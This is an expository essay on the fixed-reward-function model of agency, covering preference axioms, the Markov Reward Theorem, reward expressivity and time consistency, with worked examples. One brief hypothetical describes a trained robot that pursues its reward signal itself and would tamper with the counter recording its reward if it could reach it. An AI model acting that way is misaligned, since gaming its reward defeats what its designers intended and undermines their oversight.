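# The fixed-reward-function model of agency and its assumption that preferences do not change

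## What the model says and what counts as a change of preference

The fixed-reward-function model of agency is the standard formal account of a rational agent in economics, decision theory and much of artificial intelligence. It represents an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) by one function that assigns numbers to outcomes or to steps of behaviour. The agent chooses whatever it expects to yield the highest total. Its beliefs and circumstances may change, but the function, and therefore what the agent ultimately wants, stays the same from its first choice to its last.

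People do not obviously fit this picture. In their 2023 book *Preference Change*, the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli describe a child who wanted to be a firefighter but as an adult would rather be a tax accountant. They note that decision theory assumed static preferences for most of its history. How much harm this assumption does depends on exactly what it excludes, which we need a few definitions to state.

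### Preferences, utilities and rewards

The most basic part of the model is a preference relation, an agent's ranking of outcomes or of gambles over outcomes. The notation A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B; if both hold, the agent is indifferent. A utility function U assigns each option a number so that U(A) ≥ U(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

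The size of the numbers starts to matter once the agent is unsure what will happen. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Suppose that, counting the effort of applying, acceptance has a utility of 20 and rejection has −10, while not applying has 0. If the applicant puts the chance of acceptance at 40 per cent, the expected utility of applying (the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. This is higher than the utility of not applying, so the applicant should apply.

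Most agents choose more than once, and for them the usual tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and one reward function. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the reward function assigns a number to that single step. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the branch of AI in which machines learn from reward by trial and error, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Since behaviour may go on without end and the sum could then be infinite, modellers usually add a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that scales down the reward of each later step. The quantity to maximise is then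 the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Suppose a person is sitting in a café where each time step is worth 1 to her. She can stay, or she can spend one step worth 0 walking to another café, where each step is worth 2. Let γ be 0.9. Staying for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Staying for good in the second café would be worth 20, but the walk delays it by one step, so moving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. She should move now, because staying one more step before walking is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. The best policy is therefore to walk when in the first café and stay when in the second. For a less patient person, γ is lower. At γ = 0.5, moving now and staying for good are worth the same, and below that staying is better.

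The figure of 18 depends on the reward function staying fixed. Most of that total comes from steps well in the future, and the calculation assumes that she will still value the second café at 2 when she reaches them.

### The reward hypothesis and the reach of the model

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected running total of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a 2023 paper by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines this claim, which is known as the reward hypothesis. A chess player might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot in a maze might receive −1 for every step before the exit, which makes the fastest way out the best one.

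Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas, though they grant that the word is unfair to it. Sutton offered it as a way of organising thought about goals, and it helped to produce many of the field's best-known algorithms. Abel and colleagues object that researchers now tend to presuppose it. The hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and they doubt that all goals do. They ask, for instance, how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

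Economists had a closely related model long before learning machines existed. In 1937, Paul Samuelson proposed that a good received after a delay of t periods is worth its immediate value divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is a discount rate. The café example uses the same arithmetic, with γ = 1/(1 + r), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11 per cent per step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Samuelson's formula still dominates economic analysis. Decision theorists mostly work with expected utility, as in the university case. AI theorists use the model more speculatively, to reason about machines that nobody has built yet. Abel and colleagues have reservations about reward, but they think reinforcement learning could become the general framework for a science of intelligent agents.

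### What "fixed" allows and what it forbids

An agent with a fixed reward function can still change a great deal. In an MDP, it can start out knowing nothing, revise its estimates of how much reward each state leads to as it tries things out, and end up with a completely different policy. The reward function can also favour behaviour that varies from day to day. Someone who orders fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday may have a constant ranking that places a varied week above a monotonous one. Only the ranking of complete outcomes has to stay constant, where a complete outcome includes every detail that matters to the agent.

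Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory makes this restriction explicit. In his model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an agent's liking for a holiday in Florida can change as the agent learns about the weather there. The agent's ranking of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how everything turns out, never changes. News about the weather affects only how likely a sunny or stormy Florida is, not how good either would be.

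A preference can be derived or fundamental. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the difference with two lottery tickets, one in each hand. You have no reason to favour either until you learn that the left one is the winner, and then you want that one. Your new preference is derived because it follows from a new belief and a preference you already had for winning tickets over losing ones. A fundamental preference does not depend in this way on beliefs about how to get something else. One rough test is to keep asking a person why they prefer something. Eventually they have no further reason to give and just like one thing more than the other.

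One can sort everyday changes of mind by their cause. Two of the following three cases come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A shopper buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and she switches brands when she stops believing it, which is a change of information. A commuter who cycles to work takes the bus when it rains, which is a change of circumstances, and a single policy covers both kinds of day. A third person grows tired of her favourite mustard and starts to like another brand better, though she has learned nothing new about either and the shop still stocks both. Her fundamental preference has changed, and a fixed function over mustards cannot represent that change.

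Behaviour alone often fails to show which of these has happened. In the café example, suppose the person was about to walk to the second café but stays where she is. She may have learned that the second café never served the cake she was counting on, and without cake each step there is worth only 1. Moving is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, less than the 10 she gets by staying. Or roadworks may have lengthened the walk from one step to seven, which makes moving worth 0.9⁷ × 20, or about 9.6. Or she may have tired of the jazz that the second café plays, so that a step there has dropped from 2 to 1 and moving is again worth 9. An observer sees her stay in all three cases, and the cake and the jazz even lead to the same sum. But her reward function changes only in the jazz case, where the same café playing the same music has gone from 2 to 1. In the cake case, it always gave 2 to the café with cake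 and 1 to the café without, and she was wrong about which of them she would find.

It is sometimes unclear whether a person's preferences have changed or only their circumstances. Appetite follows blood sugar, and sexual behaviour varies with hormones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible to speak of "visceral preferences" here and to treat the bodily changes as closely connected with changes of preference. A modeller could equally treat hunger as a circumstance, like rain, and keep one function that values food more in a hungry state than in a full one. The mathematics allows this, but the same method might then also explain the mustard example without a change of preference. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can explain even addiction and fashion.

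A change of fundamental preference can also involve more than reversing one comparison. Suppose the mustard buyer used to rank three brands A ≻ B ≻ C and now prefers C to A. Her new ranking could be C ≻ A ≻ B or C ≻ B ≻ A, and knowing only that she has come to prefer C doesn't tell us where B belongs. Sometimes there is no earlier ranking to change. Strohmaier and Messerli count it as preference change when a person browsing a film service, with no settled view of most of the titles, comes to rank them. A fixed utility function rules this out too, because it assigns every film a value from the start.

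### Describing, judging and designing

People put the model to three different uses, and the assumption that preferences do not change means something different in each.

One use of the model is to describe behaviour. Many economists hold that a preference is just a pattern of choice, so someone who strictly prefers tea to coffee is someone who never takes the coffee when both are available. On that view, her preferences count as fixed if and only if a single function fits the record of her choices. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view. They take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, partly because "she chose tea because she prefers it" seems to explain her choice, which it could not do if the preference were just the choice itself. They therefore think a model can reproduce every choice and still fail because it misdescribes the person's mind. Much of the disagreement over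 whether tastes "really" change comes from this disagreement about what preferences are. More data on choices will not resolve it, since the two sides disagree about what the data are evidence of.

The model can also serve as a standard of rationality, so that a person whose choices do not fit it is judged to be at fault. It is easy to move from using the model as a description to using it as a standard, and Samuelson tried to prevent this. In his 1937 paper, he explicitly disavowed any connection between his notion of utility and human welfare, and rejected the idea that such mathematics could guide ethical judgments of policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists nevertheless now widely treat his discounting formula as the rational standard, and even regard some departures from it as grounds for policy intervention. Evidence that people's tastes change counts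 against the model as a description, but does little by itself against the model as a standard, which has to be judged by arguments about what reason requires.

Finally, engineers use the model to design machines. The reward function an engineer writes is a design choice, not a description of anyone, so whether it should stay constant should be judged by the results. A constant function might suit a chess program but work badly in a household assistant whose owner's wishes change over the years.

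### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

The word "reward" is also ambiguous in the engineering use. In reinforcement learning, a reward is primarily a number that a program computes during training. The learning algorithm uses it to adjust the system's policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In everyday speech, a reward is something the recipient wants, but a system can be trained with this number without wanting it.

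Definitions in the field differ on whether reward belongs inside the agent. One common convention puts the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it at will. Murphy, by contrast, defines the reward function as what "the agent uses to measure the value of performing an action", and describes an agent that works out its rewards internally by comparing its own state with its goal. Reward computed inside the agent looks much more like a desire than reward computed outside it, which resembles an examiner's marking scheme.

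A robot might get +1 during training for every empty drinks can it collects. Training may produce a robot that pursues cans, one that pursues shiny cylinders, or one that pursues the +1 itself and would get it by other means if it could. All three behave alike and earn the same reward as long as every shiny cylinder in the building is a can and the robot can't reach the counter that records its reward. Sutton's hypothesis is a claim about how one can express a goal, not about which goal, if any, a system acquires from training on a given signal.

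The difference between the training signal and the system's own aims matters considerably for the assumption that preferences are fixed. The signal is fixed if the engineers don't change the code that computes it, which anyone with access can check. The system's aims, if it has any, may change many times as training reshapes its policy. The signal may no longer exist once training ends, though the robot can keep collecting cans for years without anyone counting them.

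## How axioms on preferences produce a single reward function

The can-collecting robot's engineers chose its reward function, but nobody has written one down for a person. Even with a machine, engineers usually know what it should do before they know which rewards would make it do that. The case for representing goals by one fixed function therefore starts from preferences. Theorists list conditions, called axioms, that a ranking of outcomes might satisfy, and prove that any ranking that satisfies them orders outcomes by their total reward under some reward function. The proofs show exactly where the model requires something to stay the same.

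### Four axioms and a utility function

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard axioms in the 1940s as part of their theory of games. The axioms apply to gambles as well as to sure outcomes. The notation pA + (1 − p)C means a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and A ~ B means indifference between A and B. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

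Completeness means that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone offered an apple or a banana may like them equally, but must have some view of how they compare. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes chocolate at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as an apple, must like chocolate at least as much as an apple.

Independence means that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if two coins have the same chance of landing heads, and both give chocolate on tails, they differ only in what they give on heads. If one gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, a person who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin. Continuity means that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes the gamble pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. For example,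 if another person likes chocolate best, then bananas, then apples, some gamble between chocolate and an apple is exactly as good to them as a banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents it and values every gamble at its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The theorem justifies the averaging that the university applicant's calculation took for granted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to build the function. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that makes a gamble exactly as good as having that outcome for sure. If chocolate is best, an apple is worst, and a sure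 banana is as good as a 60 per cent chance of chocolate and a 40 per cent chance of an apple, the banana's utility is 0.6. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that two sets of numbers mean the same thing when they produce the same ranking.

Not everyone accepts the axioms. Abel and colleagues question completeness in *Three Dogmas* when they doubt that a walk on the beach and a breakfast share a scale. Independence conflicts with a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent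 chance of one million. Both options in the first pair include an 89 per cent chance of one million, and replacing it with an 89 per cent chance of nothing gives the second pair. Under independence, that replacement cannot change which option a person prefers.

None of the four axioms involves time, though. They treat each outcome as a single object, whether a banana or a whole life.

### From whole histories to single steps

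When an agent makes many choices, the outcomes are histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to gambles over histories, assigns a number to each whole history but does not divide that number among the steps.

Sometimes no division is possible. Suppose the diner who likes variety is planning two days instead of a week. Having fish one day and chicken the other has a utility of 1, in either order, and having the same dish twice has a utility of 0. This ranking satisfies all four axioms. If a fish dinner were always worth a, a chicken dinner were always worth b, and the two days' values added up, then a + b would have to be greater than both 2a and 2b. That is impossible, because a + b is the average of 2a and 2b.

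One solution is to let a dinner's reward depend on what came before it. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always define the reward of a step t after a history h as u(h·t) − u(h), the amount by which t raises the utility of the history. The diner then gets more reward from chicken after fish than from chicken after chicken, and the rewards add up correctly by definition. But computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past. Thirty days with two possible dishes already allow 2³⁰ histories, more than a billion.

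The reward functions in standard MDPs are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current step. This makes them much simpler than a utility over histories, and deriving a Markov reward function from such a utility requires a further axiom.

### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

The axiom that Bowling and colleagues add applies when the same step, t, comes before both options, A and B. It governs how strongly the agent prefers t·A (t followed by A) to t·B, compared with how strongly it prefers A to B.

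A ranking can express strength of preference without any numbers, as long as it covers gambles. A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D exactly when ½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C, which is u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D) rearranged. Unequal probabilities express ratios in the same way. The axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, requires that each step t have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

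1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

In other words, putting t first multiplies the strength of the agent's preference for A over B by γ(t). For example, let γ(t) = 1, and let t be an hour's queue, A a concert and B a film. In one coin toss, heads gives the queue and then the concert, and tails gives the film at once. In another, heads gives the queue and then the film, and tails gives the concert at once. Both tosses give an even chance of each show and an even chance of queueing. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them, so the queue must be equally unwelcome before either show.

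The Markov Reward Theorem states that a ranking satisfies the four earlier axioms and this one if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward function r and a discount function γ with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is a first step, h is the rest of the history, and the empty history has a utility of 0. As before, u gives the correct ranking, and the utility of a gamble is the average over its outcomes.

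Most of the proof takes three lines. Let r(t) be the utility of a history that consists of t alone. In the axiom, let A be h and B be the empty history, which has utility 0. The two gambles are equally good, so their utilities are equal. Multiplying both utilities by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

Applying the formula repeatedly to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same for every step, this is the discounted sum from the café example. The preferences determine γ, and they determine r apart from its unit. A γ of 1 throughout gives a plain total, and a γ of 0 at some step makes everything after that step irrelevant, as at the end of a game. Guaranteeing a constant γ requires a stronger axiom. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) states one under the name "fixed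 discount indifference".

The theorem holds in both directions, so anyone who expresses a goal as a Markov reward function assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms. Abel and colleagues think designers should ask each time whether that assumption is appropriate, and be open to other ways of describing goals.

### No experience may reverse a ranking

The formula has a consequence that matters a great deal for preference change. Take two futures that begin with the same step, t·A and t·B, and subtract their utilities:

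u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

The reward for t cancels out. If γ(t) is above 0, the two differences have the same sign, so t·A ≽ t·B exactly when A ≽ B. If γ(t) is 0, the agent is indifferent to everything that follows t. A step can therefore weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but it cannot reverse one. The same holds for any number of steps in a row, because their discounts multiply.

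Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make this condition an axiom, which they call memorylessness. They prove that memorylessness and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms together yield the same formula, with a reward and a multiplier for each step. Bowling and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent if γ(t) may be any positive number, including numbers above 1.

The diner who likes variety violates memorylessness. She ranks fish followed by chicken above fish twice, so memorylessness would require her to prefer chicken to fish. But she also ranks chicken followed by fish above chicken twice, so it would also require her to prefer fish to chicken.

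Suppose the woman who tired of her mustard had expected to tire of it. Today she prefers a jar of brand A to a jar of brand B. She also prefers a year of A followed by a jar of B to a year of A followed by another jar of A. These preferences are consistent, and she could hold both for her whole life. The four original axioms allow them, but the fifth rules them out because a year of A reverses the ranking of the jars that follow.

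So the step from utilities to rewards excludes changes in someone's ultimate ranking. It also excludes rankings that never change but in which the value of what comes next depends on the past, unless the description of the next step includes whatever matters about the past.

### One ranking at one time

The theorem also leaves out when the agent holds its preferences, since ≽ has no time index in any of the five axioms. The statement t·A ≽ t·B expresses a judgment the agent makes now, before t, about two futures that begin with t. It does not describe how the agent will compare A and B once t is over.

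The person who tired of the second café's jazz values each step there at 2 on Monday and at 1 on Tuesday. Each day's ranking comes from a Markov reward function and satisfies all five axioms. The theorem applies to each day separately and gives two reward functions, and nothing in it requires them to be equal.

Theorists add the missing assumption, that preferences stay fixed, when they use the theorem for planning. For example, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that under memorylessness, at least one best policy depends only on the agent's current state. In their proof, an agent that has already travelled some path chooses the continuation that maximises the expected utility of the whole path, measured by the utility function u it had at the start. If the agent's u had changed along the way, the proof would not describe its choice.

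Bowling and colleagues take the passage of time to mean that part of a history becomes certain while the ranking stays the same. They also propose a condition called sequential consistency, which they derive from independence. It requires that if one continuation of a merely possible history is better than another, it is still better when that history is certain. Both comparisons use the same ranking ≽, so the condition doesn't prove that a rational agent keeps its preferences over time. An agent whose ranking changes overnight can satisfy sequential consistency on Monday with its old ranking and on Tuesday with its new one.

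In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) explicitly assumes that an agent's preferences do not depend on the time or on its history. Pitis offers several defences of this assumption: one can restrict the inquiry to the first moment, the standard criteria for MDPs imply it, designers build typical learning agents that way, or one can redefine the states until it holds. These are good reasons for a modeller to adopt the assumption, but they are not reasons for an agent to keep its preferences. Pitis then adds an axiom of dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank plans before an action the same way it will rank them afterwards.

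*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows the structure most clearly because it gives the agent a separate ranking ≽₍ₜ₎ for each date t. Completeness, transitivity and continuity apply to each ranking separately, so linking the rankings at neighbouring dates requires a further axiom. Under that axiom, if the agent would rank one continuation at least as high as another tomorrow in every possible state, it must also rank them that way today. Most of the literature leaves the dates out and, as Abel and Ho observe, researchers usually take goals as fixed.

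### A cliff walk that no constant discount fits

Even an agent whose ranking never changes, and whose experiences never reverse it, may not fit a standard MDP. Pitis shows this with an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff, which has three parallel paths. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four mixed routes, and the table below compares all seven utilities with those possible under a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

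| Route | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, wait one step, jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, wait one step, jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |

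Nothing in the column of utilities looks irrational. The low path is best, reaching it sooner is better than reaching it later, and someone who never jumps is better off high up than in the middle.

The two routes that include waiting show why a fixed discount fails. On the middle path, waiting one step and then jumping is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for waiting one step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path, the same reasoning gives 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on a path forever means collecting its waiting reward at every step, which is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 on the middle path and −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30 on the high path. The reward function therefore ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high path, which is the wrong order.

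No other constant discount helps. The waiting reward is 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path, so it is larger on the middle path by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1.

The errors are limited, because Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function makes the correct policy the best one and gives it the correct value. In the table, too, the errors affect only the two routes on which the agent never jumps. They would matter to an agent that cannot find the best policy and has to compare two poor ones. Pitis thinks this may be normal for any agent with complicated goals.

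The cliff does fit the formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the discount γ(t) may differ between steps. If waiting one step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, then staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting once before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. If waiting one step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, then staying there forever is worth 0, and waiting once is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70. The other steps keep the discount of 0.9. The walker's latest step now affects how much the rest of the walk matters, but never which continuation is better.

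Unlike Bowling and colleagues, Pitis lets the discount exceed 1 at some steps. Suppose staying on the high path had a discount of 1.2, but the walker slipped down to the middle path half the time and then jumped to the low one. Trying to stay high would have a finite value of 182.5, because the walker is practically certain to slip eventually.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The cliff example starts from preferences over outcomes. A designer can also start from behaviour, by naming the policies that count as doing a task properly and looking for a reward function that makes exactly those policies best. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this approach and two others, in which the designer ranks either policies or histories of a given length. Their main result is that, for each approach, there are some tasks in some environments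 that no Markov reward function can capture.

One example is a robot on a grid whose state is its position. Its task is to always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. If a reward function made all four of these policies best, then going north, south, east or west would each be a best action in every square. But any policy that takes a best action in every square is itself a best policy, so a robot that zigzags would earn as much reward as one that keeps going straight.

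A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. By the same argument, if a reward function makes both acceptable policies best, then both actions are best in both states. The two policies that repeat one action are then also best, even though they fail the task. Bowling and colleagues trace this problem to their fifth axiom, and the same problem arises with the diner's wish for variety.

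Abel, Dabney and colleagues also describe a less worrying failure, in which a designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in the action it chooses in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start. The two policies lead to the same histories, so a preference between them cannot be about outcomes.

To find out how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were harder to express. It was easier to find a reward function when the acceptable policies only had to be near the best and ahead of all the others, instead of exactly tied for best. These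 experiments show that the failures are not isolated cases, but they don't show how often a real designer would meet one, because random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want machines to do.

The 2021 paper also gives designers an efficient algorithm that, for a known finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Knowing the environment matters because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

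### What the repairs cost

Defenders of reward answer most of these examples by adding information to the state. If the state includes yesterday's dinner, a Markov reward function can capture the diner's taste for variety by giving 1 for a change and 0 for a repeat. If the robot's state includes the direction of its last move, a reward function can penalise turning. Bowling and colleagues report that a simple construction of this kind also resolves the example with two states and two actions.

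This requires memory, and the amount depends on the task. The diner needs to remember only one dish. In the worst case the agent needs its entire history, and Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible situations then grows so fast with the length of the history that learning may be hopeless. An agent that never meets the same situation twice has little to generalise from. Pitis describes a more compact method, which groups together all histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. A problem with finitely many original states can still produce infinitely many groups.

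Engineers can handle some rewards that depend on history with a reward machine, which has finitely many internal states that change as events occur. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine keeps just enough memory to make such a reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work. The designer has to know in advance which events matter, and a machine with finitely many states cannot keep an unlimited count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) tries to overcome the second limitation with a richer language for describing tasks.

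Variable discounting requires a discount as well as a reward for each kind of step, and the discount is hard to set by judgment. It depends on how long a step lasts, just as a yearly interest rate differs from a monthly one, and small errors in it can have large effects. In Pitis's example of a constant reward received forever, raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value by more than 10 per cent. Variable discounting also does not help with the diner or the robot on the grid, because no positive discount can reverse a ranking.

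A more radical option is to drop one of the axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity and keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms along with a version of the fifth. The single reward then becomes a list of rewards in order of priority, where a lower item matters only to break ties in the items above it. A machine could then put safety before speed, so that no gain in speed would make up for a loss of safety. But the utilities still follow the formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h), with lists in place of single numbers, so a shared first step cannot reverse the ranking of what comes after it.

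Ordinary Markov rewards are appealing largely because they are convenient. Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of stating goals and find that most can express more than a Markov reward can. But Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that find the best policy by calculating each state's value from those of the states that can follow it. Researchers have arguably chosen their rules for combining rewards to keep that calculation simple.

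Combining two goals can make memory necessary even when each goal by itself is an ordinary MDP. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted values from play and work gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing one day and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing two days first.

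The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. If the agent repeats the calculation from scratch each day, it will get the same answer and play every day, which is the worst of the four plans. To follow the best plan, it must remember how far each goal has already been discounted. Discounted from the first day, play on the second day has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. With those weights, working at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work. Pitis shows that this kind of memory requires one extra parameter for each goal.

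## Planning over time when the next decision uses different preferences

The agent that replans its work and play every day never starts work, because each plan depends on a choice that the agent makes differently the next day. Every plan of more than one step depends on later choices, and the usual method for finding the best plan assumes that whoever makes those choices will want what the planner wants now.

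### The Bellman equation

Let V(s), the value of a state s, be the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get from s onwards. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, based it on this equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and Σ sums over every possible s′. The agent takes the action a that makes the bracketed expression largest. It does not have to compare whole futures, because V(s′) already covers everything after the next step.

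In the café example, a step is worth 1 in the first café and 2 in the second, the walk takes one step worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Nothing is left to chance, so the equation becomes

V(first) = the larger of 1 + 0.9 V(first) and 0.9 V(second),

V(second) = the larger of 2 + 0.9 V(second) and 0.9 V(first).

The solution is V(first) = 18 and V(second) = 20, as before.

The same V appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, it is the value of a state to the agent choosing now. On the right, it is the value of the next state, assuming that whoever chooses there picks the best action by the same r and γ. The value of 20 for the second café is therefore correct only if the person who arrives there wants to stay.

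Suppose instead that her taste flips permanently on arrival. She now values each step in the first café at 2 and each step in the second at 1. She faces the old problem with the cafés swapped, so she walks back and stays there. By today's function, the trip is two steps of walking, worth nothing, followed by a permanent stay in the first café at 1 per step. That is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, which is less than both the 18 given by the equation and the 10 she would get by never leaving.

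To avoid the mistake, she needs to use the later function to predict what she will do on arrival and today's function to measure what that is worth to her now. Being in the second café is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 by today's function, instead of 20. Moving is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so she stays where she is. Her new self would value the walk back at 18, but whether today's choice should give any weight to that is a separate, ethical question. The Bellman equation covers the special case in which one function is used for both prediction and evaluation.

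The corrected calculation requires her to know her future tastes. According to Mistri, in *Changing Preferences and Cognitive Processes*, standard economics has dealt with this problem by assuming either that a consumer's preferences are stable for life or that the consumer knows exactly how they will change.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

A later choice can also depart from the plan when nobody's tastes have flipped. To keep the possible causes apart, Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gives the agent a separate preference relation for each date and defines three properties. One can illustrate them with three questions about money:

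- **Now:** today, do you prefer $100 today or $105 in a week?
- **Ahead:** today, do you prefer $100 in four weeks or $105 in five weeks?
- **Later:** four weeks from today, do you prefer $100 at once or $105 in a week?

Stationarity means that Now and Ahead get the same answer, so delaying both payments equally makes no difference. Time invariance means that Now and Later get the same answer, so the agent applies the same rule whatever the date. Time consistency means that Ahead and Later get the same answer. These two questions concern the same payments on the same dates but are asked at different times. In Halevy's full definitions, the answers must match for all amounts, dates and delays.

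Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third. If Now matches both Ahead and Later, then Ahead must match Later, and the same argument works for the other pairs. The woman in the café has stationary preferences both before and after her taste flips, since she uses ordinary discounted sums throughout. But her rule changes, so time invariance fails, and therefore time consistency must fail too.

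Time consistency can also hold when the other two properties fail. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), which started the economic study of this problem, gives an example in which Strotz looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. Suppose he would rather drink it on the 26th than on the 25th or the 27th. He then prefers the later of the 25th and 26th but the earlier of the 26th and 27th, which violates stationarity. He would rather wait a day if offered the bottle on the 25th, but not if offered it on the 26th, which violates time invariance. Yet he never changes his mind about which day is best, and a single function that takes the date into account describes all of these preferences.

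So a planner needs time consistency but not stationarity or time invariance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences, while stationarity has none. Economists have often conflated the two because each implies the other if time invariance is assumed.

### How an unchanging rule reverses a choice

Suppose that on Monday an agent can choose between a reward of 10 on Tuesday and a reward of 15 on Wednesday. The agent gives full weight to immediate rewards and half weight to all later ones. On Monday, the 10 is worth 5 and the 15 is worth 7.5, so the agent prefers to wait for the 15. On Tuesday, the 10 is immediate and worth the full 10, while the 15 is still worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10 if it is free to choose again.

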